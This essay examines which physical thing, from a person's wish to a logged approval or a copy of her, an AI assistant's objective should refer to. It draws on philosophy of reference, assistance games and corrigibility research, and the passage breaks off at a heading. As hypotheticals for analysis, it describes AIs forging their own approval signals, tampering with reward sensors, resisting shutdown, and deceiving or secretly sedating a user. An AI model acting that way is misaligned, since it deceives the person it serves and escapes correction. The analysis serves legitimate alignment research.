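# Which physical system is "the human" an AI serves?

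## The physical steps between a person and the signal an AI receives

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that works for someone needs some way to identify that person. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, call the person an AI should serve its *principal*. The word comes from economics, where an employer is a principal and the employee who acts on the employer's behalf is an agent. Employees seldom have trouble identifying their employer, but a computer program starts with no information about who its principal is. It receives text and numbers over a wire, and several physical steps separate the person from the place where these arrive. The program could turn out to serve one of those steps, or a duplicate of the person, instead of the person.

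### From Alice's wish to the reward

Suppose Alice's AI assistant has drafted a letter to her landlord, and she wants to send it. Her brain sends signals through her nerves to her fingers, which type "approve". The keyboard turns the key presses into a message, which travels over a network to the assistant's software. The software writes "draft 12, approved" in a log. That night, a training program reads the log and gives the assistant a reward of 1 for the draft. It would have given 0 for a rejection.

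A *reward* is a number that a training program uses to adjust an AI, making behaviour that earned a high number more likely. The adjustment changes the AI's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. One step is *upstream* of another if it comes earlier in the series of causes, and *downstream* if it comes later. For example, Alice's fingers are downstream of her brain and upstream of the log. The keyboard, the network and the log make up the *input channel*. The mark recorded at the end of the channel, which is supposed to show that Alice approves, is the *approval signal*.

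A capable AI also has a *world model*, an internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. If the assistant can plan Alice's week, its world model probably has parts that correspond to Alice, her keyboard and the log. The AI's *objective* is whatever its choices serve to achieve. A *utility function* expresses an objective by giving every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. This differs from a reward, which is an event in training. A utility function also ranks outcomes in which no reward arrives, and an AI that learned from rewards need not have reward as its objective. The assistant's utility function might give 1 to every outcome in which Alice is content with her letters, and 0 to the rest. The name "Alice" in that sentence needs a *referent*, the thing in the world it stands for, and there are at least nine candidates.

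| Candidate | In Alice's case | How it can come apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The wish | Her wanting the letter to go out | She can want this and never get round to typing |
| The brain | The organ in which the wish arises | It holds other wishes, some of which conflict with this one |
| The living body | The whole woman, hands included | It lives on while she sleeps and has no thought of letters |
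| The keystrokes | Seven key presses | A colleague at her desk can make the same seven |
| The message | A packet of data on the network | An impostor can send one from elsewhere |
| The recorded approval | A line in the log | A bug can write the line when no message came |
| The reward | The number 1 | The training program can read the wrong line |
| A copy of Alice | A second being with her memories and character | It can approve a letter that Alice has since thought better of |
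| A simulation of Alice | A computation that works out what she would do | It can run without her knowledge, and get her wrong |

Alice's wish, her keystrokes, the log and the reward usually agree, so the question is easy to miss. It is also hard to settle from experience, because what happens on ordinary days fits "do what Alice wishes" and "do what leads to an approval in the log" equally well. Philosophical theories of reference deal with a similar puzzle about human speech, such as why "Alice" names the woman and not the sound of her voice on the telephone. The answer matters in practice for an AI because an objective that refers to the log gives it a reason to write the approval itself.

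### Serving a person instead of a list of values

The main alternative to pointing an AI at a person is to write human values into it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) argues against this because human values are tacit, depend on context and keep changing, and instead proposes building an AI that leaves people able to correct it. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Seth Herd (2025) takes a similar view of AI that follows its principal's instructions. Herd thinks this is probably easier than full alignment with human values, though harder than it once seemed to him, and that people could instruct such an AI to be honest and to help with its own alignment. A commenter on the essay objected that an AI must weigh how a request would affect everyone else, which requires understanding human values and applying them well, so following instructions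 does not avoid the hard task. Closer to Alice's case, Herd also lists the problem of how an AI can identify its principal, tell the principal from ever better impersonators, and decide what to do if the principal is missing or dead. Herd has no good solutions and is unsure how severe these problems are. Pointing does seem easier in terms of the quantity of information, because picking out Alice takes far less than describing everything she cares about. But the pointer can still pick out the wrong thing, so that the assistant faithfully serves the log instead of Alice.

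### Assistance games

Much of the mathematical work on serving a person begins after someone has already answered the question. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition of what researchers now call an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human **H** and a robot **R**, who act in the same world and always receive the same reward. Only **H** knows what that reward depends on. The definition has these parts:

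- a set S of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the robot;
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which turns a state, a pair of actions and the parameter into a number;
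- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At the start, the human observes θ and the robot does not. At each step, both see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see each other's actions. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, so the robot does not need to remember the rest of the history.

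Their example about office supplies shows the mechanism. Alice, the human, values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If Alice considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth 1. A robot that assumed she was doing this, and that began with every value of θ equally likely, could conclude only that θ is above one half. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If both players instead understand one of each to mean that Alice values the two items almost equally, she can make one of each, losing 0.04 on her own items, and the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. Alice therefore has a reason to teach the robot, which is missing from a model in which the human behaves as if no robot existed.

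All of this works because the robot sees what Alice made. If θ is 0.1, she much prefers staples and makes two of them. If a faulty sensor then reports two paperclips, the robot makes 90 paperclips, worth 9, instead of 90 staples, worth 81. The definition does not allow for this error, because **R** observes the human's action directly, with no keyboard or log in between.

A modeller could try to repair this by including the keyboard, and its possible failures, in the set of states. The robot would then see only a state that Alice's action had affected, which would make the game different and harder. The modeller would also still have to decide what aᴴ stands for, such as a movement of Alice's fingers or the decision in her head. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their model with one by Alan Fern and others, which treats the human as part of the environment. They had a good reason to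 make the human a separate actor, because the model could not otherwise represent the human's incentive to teach. But this means the game specifies in advance what **H** is, and nothing in the physical world is labelled that way for a robot.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption at a much larger scale. In its assistance game, modelled on the video game Minecraft, a human and an AI assistant build a house block by block. The parameter θ is the plan of the whole house, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and only the human can see it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players a point, and each wrong one loses them a point. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions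 to search ahead through possible moves.

A program that stood in for the human finished about 71 per cent of a house alone, using 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, it finished about 80 per cent using 158 actions, and the assistant built 27 per cent of the house. A more standard learning method, in its basic form, produced an assistant that gave no help. In a separate study with live players, the new assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human partner.

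Laidlaw and colleagues propose assistance games as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chat assistants, in which people judge an AI's responses and training favours the ones they prefer. An unhelpful response can fool the judges, so this method can reward deception. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's true goal rather than on anyone's judgement of the result, and they conclude that this removes the incentive to deceive. That holds in their Minecraft environment, which computes the reward from a hidden plan, but there is no such plan for Alice. The environment also gives the assistant a history that records the human's actions separately, so the assistant never has to work out which part of the world is the human. In training, a program that predicted human play supplied those actions, and in the final study a person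 did. The equations are the same in both cases, so they cannot specify that the assistant should serve Alice rather than a simulation of her.

### Corrigibility

Other researchers have focused less on learning what the principal wants and more on keeping the AI open to correction. The standard definition appears in *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a report by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. An AI is *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents by default have an incentive to resist attempts to shut them down or change their preferences.

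The report examined a deliberately simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. Pressing the button should make the agent shut down safely. The agent should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and any new subsystem it builds should inherit the same behaviour. None of the utility functions the four researchers examined met all their requirements. In Alice's terms, the button is a late step, like the line in the log, because it is a physical object downstream of a decision in somebody's head. Either can happen without the other. The definition refers further upstream, to the creators and what they regard as a correction, and it assumes there is a fact about who they are.

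Potham and Harms propose an AI whose whole purpose is corrigibility, which means empowering "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control it. If the principal tells it to maximise a company's profits, it first asks over what period and by what methods, and it makes sure that the principal can change or stop the order at any time. Potham and Harms take the designation of the principal as given. They call the representation of the principal a critical design choice, and they propose to compare several places to keep it: the running conversation, a standing text like the instructions that developers give a chatbot, the model's own parameters, a learned vector that the system adds to each input, and an external database. They would score each for accuracy, stability, ease of updating and resistance to manipulation.

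Those are sensible tests of how well an AI retains what it knows about its principal, but they bear less on who or what that knowledge is about. A database can record Alice's tastes in detail, including how she prefers to be addressed, without settling whether the entry refers to the woman, her user account or whatever produces approvals under her name. Potham and Harms also plan trials with conflicting stakeholders and unclear authority. These come closer to the question, but a dispute between two people over who is in charge differs from a mismatch between one person and her log. Herd thinks Harms's proposal is probably a better target than instruction-following, but still counts defining the principal among the problems it does not avoid.

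Suppose Alice reads draft 13, finds it too angry to send and types "reject", but a software fault writes "approved" into the log. Once the assistant detects the fault, it has reason to hold the letter back if its objective refers to Alice, but it has nothing to correct if its objective refers to the log.

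## Choosing which of these steps the objective should refer to

Since the 1970s, philosophers of language have disagreed about what ties a name to the thing it names. An older view held that a name refers to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued instead for the *causal theory of reference*. On this theory, people first attach a name to something, which Kripke called a baptism, and other speakers pick the name up and pass it on. The name refers to the thing it was first attached to, even if the speaker is badly wrong about that thing.

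*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) illustrates this with Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano describes Gödel. But when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, because his use of the name traces back to Peano, even if Luke doesn't know that history. According to historical causal theories, as described in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who borrow a name do not even have to remember whom they borrowed it from.

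The assistant's word "Alice" can therefore refer to Alice even if the assistant wrongly believes that she is a retired judge who likes stiff letters. A description could more easily refer to the wrong person. If the designers had written "whoever types approvals at desk 4", the assistant would serve any colleague who typed approvals there.

Putnam imagined a Twin Earth with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have shared all their beliefs about "water", yet each population's word referred to its own liquid. Similarly, if a company installs assistants with the same parameters in two offices, each with a woman named Alice, the assistants can refer to different women. An engineer who examined only the parameters could not tell which Alice an assistant referred to.

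### When a name drifts

The philosopher Gareth Evans agreed that causes matter but denied that the baptism alone determines what a name refers to. His real example, which appears in a University of Washington handout on his argument, is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used the name for the island, and later speakers followed him, so its referent changed without anyone deciding to rename anything.

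Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. He imagined an impostor replacing Napoleon. If this had happened in 1814, most of what historians believe about Napoleon would still come from the original man, so the name would still refer to him, and historians would be wrong about who fought at Waterloo. If it had happened early in his career, "Napoleon" would by now refer to the impostor. Michael Devitt explains changes in reference in a related way. He holds that each new encounter with a thing ties the name to it again, and that the referent changes once enough of these ties are to something else.

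If someone takes over Alice's account, the assistant at first forms a few false beliefs about Alice. If the thief keeps the account for ten years, nearly everything in the assistant's file on "Alice" will come from the thief, and on Evans's view the name will probably refer to the thief. A designer who wants the name to keep referring to Alice has to keep renewing the assistant's contact with her.

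### One contact, several candidates

A baptism also doesn't fully determine what has been named. Suppose an engineer points the assistant's camera at Alice and enters her name. The light that reaches the lens comes from a woman, from a body, and from Alice as she is at 9.15 that morning, and her brain is controlling her expression. All of these took part in the same causal contact, so causation alone does not determine which of them now has the name. Devitt and Kim Sterelny discuss this as the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because it concerns whether the engineer named what was in front of the camera as a woman, as a body, or as something else. Words for kinds have the same problem. If an explorer names a kind by pointing to a Siberian tiger, the pointing doesn't determine whether the word applies to all tigers or only to Siberian ones.

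Devitt and Sterelny answer that whoever does the naming must have a general category in mind, such as *person*. This restores some of the role in fixing reference that Kripke had taken away from description. It also helps the engineer less than it helps parents naming a baby, because the assistant has to apply the name afterwards, and its category might include user accounts as well as people.

The assistant could perhaps defer to competent speakers, so that it means the same thing by "person" as they do. Putnam pointed out that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they use the word "elm", because they defer to experts. But competent speakers seldom need to decide whether a person is a body, a brain or something else, so they may have no settled usage for the assistant to adopt.

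### The frog and the log

The keyboard and the log raise a different problem because they lie on the same chain, at different distances from the assistant. Philosophers of mind call this the *distality problem* and often illustrate it with a frog that flicks out its tongue when something small, dark and moving crosses its view. The brain state that triggers the flick could represent a fly, a dark speck or a pattern on the retina. A frog that swallows a tiny metal ball has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents dark specks. Similarly, if Alice's assistant sends a letter because of a false log entry, whether it has made a mistake depends on which step its objective refers to.

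*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that appeal to function to answer such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that these theories derive what a representation is about from what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, favoured it for. They allow for error because a thing can fail to perform its function, as a damaged heart can fail to pump blood. Under a crude causal theory, if a small fox once triggers Joan's "cat" state, that state must represent cats or small foxes, so Joan hasn't made an error.

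Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He discussed a problem for this view using ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the low-oxygen mud where they can live. A bar magnet can draw them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Adding a light sensor would not help, since the state could then indicate "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske's solution was to require a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could be what its state represents. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is fixed after all. Even so, on Dretske's view, an assistant that can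 learn to recognise Alice's wishes from her voice, her handwriting or a call to her sister has a better claim to be tracking Alice than one that reads a single log.

Ruth Millikan looked at how an animal uses the state. The frog's tongue-flicking system survived because it fed frogs, and it fed them when the state coincided with food. The state therefore represents frog food. This seems to exclude light and retinal patterns, since neither feeds a frog. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions this exclusion. A frog catches food only if light bounces off the food and forms an image on the retina, so the light and the image may also be among the conditions for success.

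Under Karen Neander's definition, a state represents a distant cause rather than a nearer one if selection favoured responding to the nearer cause as a means of responding to the distant one, and not the other way round. She concluded that the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Its eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for detecting it.

Two processes shaped Alice's assistant, and neither theory specifies which one fixes its functions, so it is not obvious what either theory implies for Alice. The assistant's engineers connected it to the log as a means of finding out what Alice wanted. If their purposes fix its functions, Neander's rule favours Alice over the log. The training program, however, rewarded the assistant whenever the log read "approved", whether or not Alice had typed anything. If training fixes the functions, the log's role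 was like that of the flies that feed a frog, and Millikan's theory seems to favour the log.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows that what a state represents, judged by its history, can also differ from what a creature pursues. These imaginary creatures acquire a mutation that lets them see red, which they enjoy. Each morning they climb a hill to look at something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it kept them away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory the new brain state represents an absence of snorf. But the kimu will rush towards a red flag planted among the snorf. Likewise, a philosopher might have good historical reasons to say that a state in the assistant means "Alice approves", and the assistant might still pursue any log that reads "approved". What the assistant pursues matters more to the designer than what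 the state means.

The frog problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve it and describes an apparent consensus that none is convincing. Peter Schulte has proposed that a perception represents a distant object only if it is produced by a constancy mechanism, which keeps the perception steady while the stimulation varies. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that this proposal is, at its core, a narrower version of Dretske's solution, and that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it.

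Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, nevertheless favours a form of teleosemantics in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. He prefers this to the view that a symbol means whatever it best matches, because accidental matches are common and a false belief doesn't match the thing it is about. This suggests looking at what the beliefs of Alice's assistant are corrected against. If engineers correct its beliefs about Alice only when those beliefs disagree with the log, the engineers are optimising them to reflect the log.

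Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, applies the frog problem to rewards. A machine that earns reward when its camera shows piles of paperclips may have the goal of making paperclips or only of getting images of them, which it could do by taping a photograph over the lens. Like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Petersen doubts that such cases always have a definite answer, but thinks that richer contact with the world leaves fewer plausible answers. If the machine must also feel wire going in and hear clips landing on the pile to earn its reward, it becomes more plausible that its goal is paperclips. Petersen thinks evolution did something similar by giving people separate rewards for eating, sex and caring for their young, which on average lead to reproduction.

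Petersen warns that people also find ways to collect those rewards without reproducing. In Alice's case, a designer could combine her typed approval with her tone of voice and how she behaves after the letter is sent. Forging all of these is harder than forging a line in a log, so the wrong goal becomes harder to achieve. But it isn't ruled out, because an assistant that could forge them all would still receive its full reward.

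### Reinterpreting every word at once

Putnam later made a more general argument, the *model-theoretic argument*, which threatens even an AI whose beliefs are all true. A simple version needs only a rearrangement. Let I be the intended interpretation, which assigns a referent to every name and a set of things to every predicate. Let π be a function that swaps Alice with the log and leaves everything else where it is. Now define a second interpretation:

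- a name n that referred to I(n) now refers to π(I(n));
- a predicate P that applied to the things in I(P) now applies to π(x) for each x in I(P), and relations change in the same way.

Under the second interpretation, "Alice" refers to the log, and "is content" applies to the log exactly when Alice is content. So "Alice is content" is true under the second interpretation whenever it is true under the first, and the same holds for every other sentence. Any number of true sentences the assistant stores will therefore fit both interpretations. Adding "'Alice' refers to whatever caused people to use the name" doesn't help, because Putnam can reinterpret "caused" and "refers" as well.

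David Lewis replied that some things and properties are more natural than others, and that reference favours the natural ones. Philosophers call this *reference magnetism*. On Lewis's view, this is a fact about how reference works, whether or not anyone states it, so Putnam cannot treat it as another sentence to reinterpret. "Content" is a far more natural property than "content, except that the log has it in place of Alice".

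Lewis's reply rules out the swapped interpretation, but a designer has more reason to worry that the objective will refer to the log instead of to Alice. "The log reads 'approved'" involves no strange properties. It may even count as more natural, because a programmer can specify a line in a file exactly, and nobody can do that for a person. Lewis measured naturalness roughly by how short a definition would be in the terms of fundamental physics, and it is far from clear that Alice would have a shorter definition than a pattern of stored charge.

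### Whether a language model's words refer

Present-day assistants run on language models, which learn from text. Some critics argue that such a model's words cannot refer to anything because it has only ever received strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen compare two cases. In one, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace a sentence about Peano. In the other, a person called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false, but the ants have said nothing. On the causal theory, this is because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The text in a model's training data also has such a history, so the model's lack of direct contact with the world does not by itself show that its words fail to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model belongs to the community, though they think its ordinary-seeming conversation counts in favour of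 its belonging.

They also answer the objection that a model lacks the right intentions. Luke intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved incompleteness, but the word still refers to Peano when he uses it, so an intention of that kind cannot determine what the word refers to.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the model a smaller role. A model's "Shakespeare" can refer derivatively, through the original text, much as a copied page does. This works less well when a model coins a new name, since there is no earlier use to inherit from. Cappelen and Dever (2024) doubt that theories of human speech apply unchanged to AI, and argue that what fixes meaning in an AI may be partly alien to us. Mandelkern and Linzen had already noted this disagreement: Cappelen and Dever agree that a model's words refer, but think the standard causal theories are too centred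 on humans to explain why.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are entirely right that a language model's words can refer, that doesn't settle what the assistant's objective refers to in Alice's case. They separate the question of whether a model's words refer from the question of whether the model itself refers to anything, and what its objective refers to is a third question. The assistant could write "I have sent Alice's letter", with "Alice" referring to the woman, while making all its choices for the sake of the log.

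### Four cases that separate the candidates

A designer can also suppose that the objective refers to a particular step and look for a case where this goes wrong.

For an assistant that serves the log, the false approval of draft 13 was not an error to correct, and it would not have been one even if a colleague or the assistant itself had forged the entry. More observation may not help. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send it a reward to show that something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. Labelled examples favour the log for a similar reason, since the labels are themselves records.

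The forged log doesn't satisfy an objective that refers to Alice's keystrokes, because nobody typed "approve". But a thief with her keyboard can type it. The network will then transmit the key presses accurately, the log will record them accurately, and the assistant will serve the thief.

If the objective refers to Alice's living body and what it does, the thief gains nothing by typing "approve". But the thief can still threaten Alice until she types it herself. That would meet the objective, because her own brain directed her fingers to press the keys.

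The remaining option is for the objective to refer to something inside Alice's brain. The utility function suggested earlier gave 1 to every outcome in which Alice is content with her letters. The assistant could satisfy it by losing the letter and showing her a forged reply from her landlord. Without access to the evidence, she would be as content as if the letter had arrived. Petersen connects this kind of failure with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that supplies pleasant delusions for life.

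Making the objective refer to an earlier step prevents one failure but leaves the next one possible. In the last case, the assistant correctly identifies Alice and still fails her, because what she wants involves a letter and a landlord, which are both outside her head. So an objective that refers to her also needs to specify what about her matters and under what conditions her approval counts.

### Checking the whole chain

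Yudkowsky proposed something like this in 2001, calling it *causal validity semantics*. An AI built this way would see its goals as the result of a chain of causes that began with its programmers' intentions. If it discovered that a typing error had changed a goal, it would treat that goal as a mistake and look for what the programmers had meant. Alice's assistant would treat both the forged log and the stolen keyboard as breaks in the chain.

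*Technical definitions of FAI*, a later mailing-list post about "friendly AI", extends the check to the programmers. The writer does not want to rely on the hope that "my keystrokes match my dreams", and wants the AI to treat its programmers' fallible thinking as one of the causes that produced it. The writer was still working out how to do this.

Petersen discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that uses a similar idea. An AI has the goal of realising whatever values Bostrom has described in a sealed envelope. The goal stays fixed while the AI's beliefs about it improve, so the AI has reason to learn about Bostrom and little reason to harm people in the meantime. But someone could switch the envelopes. As with the log, we would then have to decide whether the AI should follow the envelope on the desk or the one Bostrom wrote.

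Checking the chain requires a standard for what counts as a fault in it. A flipped bit is an easy case, and a threat is fairly easy. It is harder to say whether Alice's approval still counts when she gives it at midnight, exhausted, after the assistant has argued with her for an hour. The causal theory cannot settle this, because the approval did come from Alice. Teleosemantics cannot settle it either, because it derives an AI's meanings from the process that shaped the AI, and here the designer is choosing that process. Both theories can still help the designer carry out a choice. They suggest keeping the AI in contact with Alice by several routes and making sure that corrections to its beliefs about her come from her.

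Cappelen and Dever face a comparable choice among theories of what fixes meaning in an AI. If different things could fix it, people need a further standard for choosing a theory, and Cappelen and Dever suggested one in earlier work, based on how much knowledge interpreters would gain. That standard suits people who want to understand an AI's statements. Someone deciding whom an AI should obey has other concerns, such as how much harm a wrong answer would do, and may reasonably choose a different standard.

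Alice may not have an answer of her own. Suppose she keeps a calendar reminder never to send letters after ten at night, and at midnight she tells the assistant to ignore it. Some philosophers would count the reminder as part of her mind, in which case the assistant has received two conflicting instructions from Alice.

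## Deciding where the person ends

Alice's assistant may delete files, move meetings and answer letters on her behalf, but it shouldn't change Alice herself. Its designer therefore has to decide which things are part of the principal, Alice, and which belong to the environment, the part of the world the assistant may alter for her. Deleting Alice's reminder about late letters is routine if the reminder belongs to the environment, but if it is part of her mind, deleting it is more like erasing one of her resolutions without her knowledge.

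### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave the best-known argument for counting things outside the body as part of the mind. They begin with Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking if it happened entirely in the head, it still counts when part of it happens on a screen.

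Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum and walks to the same place. On their account, Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. A twin with an identical body, whose notebook gives 51st Street, has a different belief and walks to a different street. Gertler, a philosopher who examines the argument critically, regards this step from processes to particular beliefs as the more contentious one.

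Four features of the notebook support their conclusion:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he accepts what he reads there automatically;
- he consciously accepted each entry in the past, and the entry is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure that belief requires the last of these, since people might acquire beliefs subliminally or through tampering with their memories. A designer has a strong reason to keep this requirement, because without it an AI could slip a false entry into the notebook and the entry might count as Otto's own belief. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of a forged entry but give no definite answer. They suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

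Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are the best-known critics of the argument, and their "Defending the Bounds of Cognition" is a chapter of Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). They object that a causal connection to a mind doesn't make something part of that mind. A pencil contributes to a mathematician's sums without doing any mathematics itself. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper have only the meaning people give them.

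Clark replied that the notebook, like a single neuron, doesn't have to think by itself. It only has to belong to a larger system that does. He also argued that symbols with conventional meanings can occur inside the head, as when someone pictures a Venn diagram. This answers the example of the pencil fairly well, but it doesn't establish how close a connection has to be, which the designer needs to know.

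### Wishes kept on a hard drive

Otto's notebook contained a fact, but a record can also contain what somebody wants. Suppose Alice thought hard about how to divide her savings among charities, saved the list on a blue hard drive and forgot the details. Her brain now holds only the resolution to follow the list on that drive. Programmers call this kind of address a *pointer*. Even a perfect scan of her brain would not reveal which charities she wants to support.

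Let t be the rule in Alice's brain and E the state of the environment, including the drive. Her utility function is then u = t(E), and the value she places on E is t(E)(E). E appears twice because it both stores her wishes and is what she evaluates. An assistant that maximised t(E)(E) could send the money to the charities on the list, or it could rewrite the list to match wherever the money already was. The designer could remove the second option by reading the drive at one fixed time, when the environment was E₀, and having the assistant maximise t(E₀)(E) instead. The assistant would then also ignore any later changes Alice made to the list herself.

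Where a wish is stored is separate from what the wish is about. Alice's list is on a drive, but she doesn't care about drives. The designer has a reason to protect her drive even if Adams and Aizawa are right that it isn't part of her mind.

### Markov blankets

Some researchers have tried to find the boundary of a person with statistics. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables B that separates an inside V from an outside E. Once B is known, learning about the inside gives no further information about the outside, and the reverse:

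p(V, E | B) = p(V | B) × p(E | B)

Suppose Alice is equally likely to want a letter sent or not. She types "approve" nine times in ten when she wants it sent, and one time in ten, by mistake, when she doesn't. The log matches what she typed 99 times in 100. Someone who sees only "approved" in the log should put the probability that she wants the letter sent at 89.2 per cent. Someone who saw her type "approve" should put it at 90 per cent. Reading the log as well would not change that, because the log depends on her wish only through what she typed.

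In a diagram of causes and effects, the blanket around a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket around Alice's brain includes her eyes, her hands and anything else that moves her hands, such as a colleague who knocks her elbow. The colleague is included because, if Alice's finger hit a key, learning about the knock makes it less likely that she meant to press it.

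But the same test allows many boundaries. In a simple version of Alice's case, a draft appears on a screen, light from the screen reaches her eyes, her brain moves her hands, and the keyboard sends a message to the log. Her eyes and hands together form a blanket around her brain. The screen and keyboard form one around her whole body. The draft and the log form a third around the screen, Alice and the keyboard. The equation holds for all three, so it doesn't determine which boundary is Alice's.

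*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to define the mind's boundary. It also concludes that the boundary is nested, exists at several scales and sometimes includes objects around the person. This may describe minds well, but a designer who has to name one principal still needs to choose a scale.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues question whether these blankets are boundaries in the world. Judea Pearl introduced them as a property of statistical models, where they help a scientist decide which variables to ignore. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others later treated them as real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. In one paper, Friston simulated particles moving in a fluid until they formed a blob, recorded which particles affected which, and looked for a Markov blanket in the resulting network.

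Bruineberg and colleagues think this mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the system being modeled. They argue that the original concept of a blanket is sound but doesn't settle where a mind ends. A stronger concept might, but only with extra assumptions about what exists, and the answer would then come from those assumptions. Alice's case supports their argument, because the three blankets came from a choice of variables that included a screen and a keyboard. If the variables had described fixed regions of space instead, Alice could have left her own blanket by walking away.

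### Respecting a boundary

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, develops the idea for AI safety by separating influence that flows inwards from influence that flows outwards. The world at each moment has four parts. In Alice's case, the *viscera* V are her brain and other organs. The *passive boundary* P, which the environment mainly controls, includes her eyes and ears. The *active boundary* A, which the viscera mainly control, includes her hands and voice. The environment E is everything else. Two quantities measure how far influence bypasses the boundary between time t and the next moment:

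- infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)
- exfiltration = I(Eₜ₊₁, Pₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Eₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the amount of information Y gives about X to someone who already knows Z. A drug that soaks through Alice's skin causes infiltration, because it affects her brain without going through her eyes or ears. A scanner that reads her wishes causes exfiltration. Real boundaries are approximate, so neither quantity has to be exactly zero. Critch adds that the system must make decisions that keep the arrangement going. This requirement excludes a stone, but it doesn't obviously exclude Alice together with her keyboard.

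Critch illustrates respect for a boundary with two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary if each opens up through its own decision process. Respecting a boundary differs from satisfying a preference. Suppose Alice would like to be calmer before she meets her landlord. If the assistant puts a sedative in her tea without telling her, it satisfies her preference but violates her boundary. If it does nothing, it respects her boundary but she stays nervous. If she asks for the sedative, she opens the boundary through her own decision.

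Critch speculates that different parties will find it easier to agree on respecting boundaries than on satisfying each other's preferences, because information and causation can be defined without reference to anyone's tastes. Boundaries appeal to Alice's designer because a rule against interfering with her doesn't require a full account of what she values. But the measure of infiltration has a serious gap, because it doesn't count deception that reaches her through her senses. A forged letter from the landlord reaches Alice through her eyes, so it causes no infiltration, however badly it misleads her. The designer would need a separate rule against deceiving her.

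Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the theory of agents, admired the proposal but doubted that every part of a boundary is either active or passive. Some parts seem to be both or neither. Alice's fingertips, for example, press the keys and feel them at the same time.

### What would act differently

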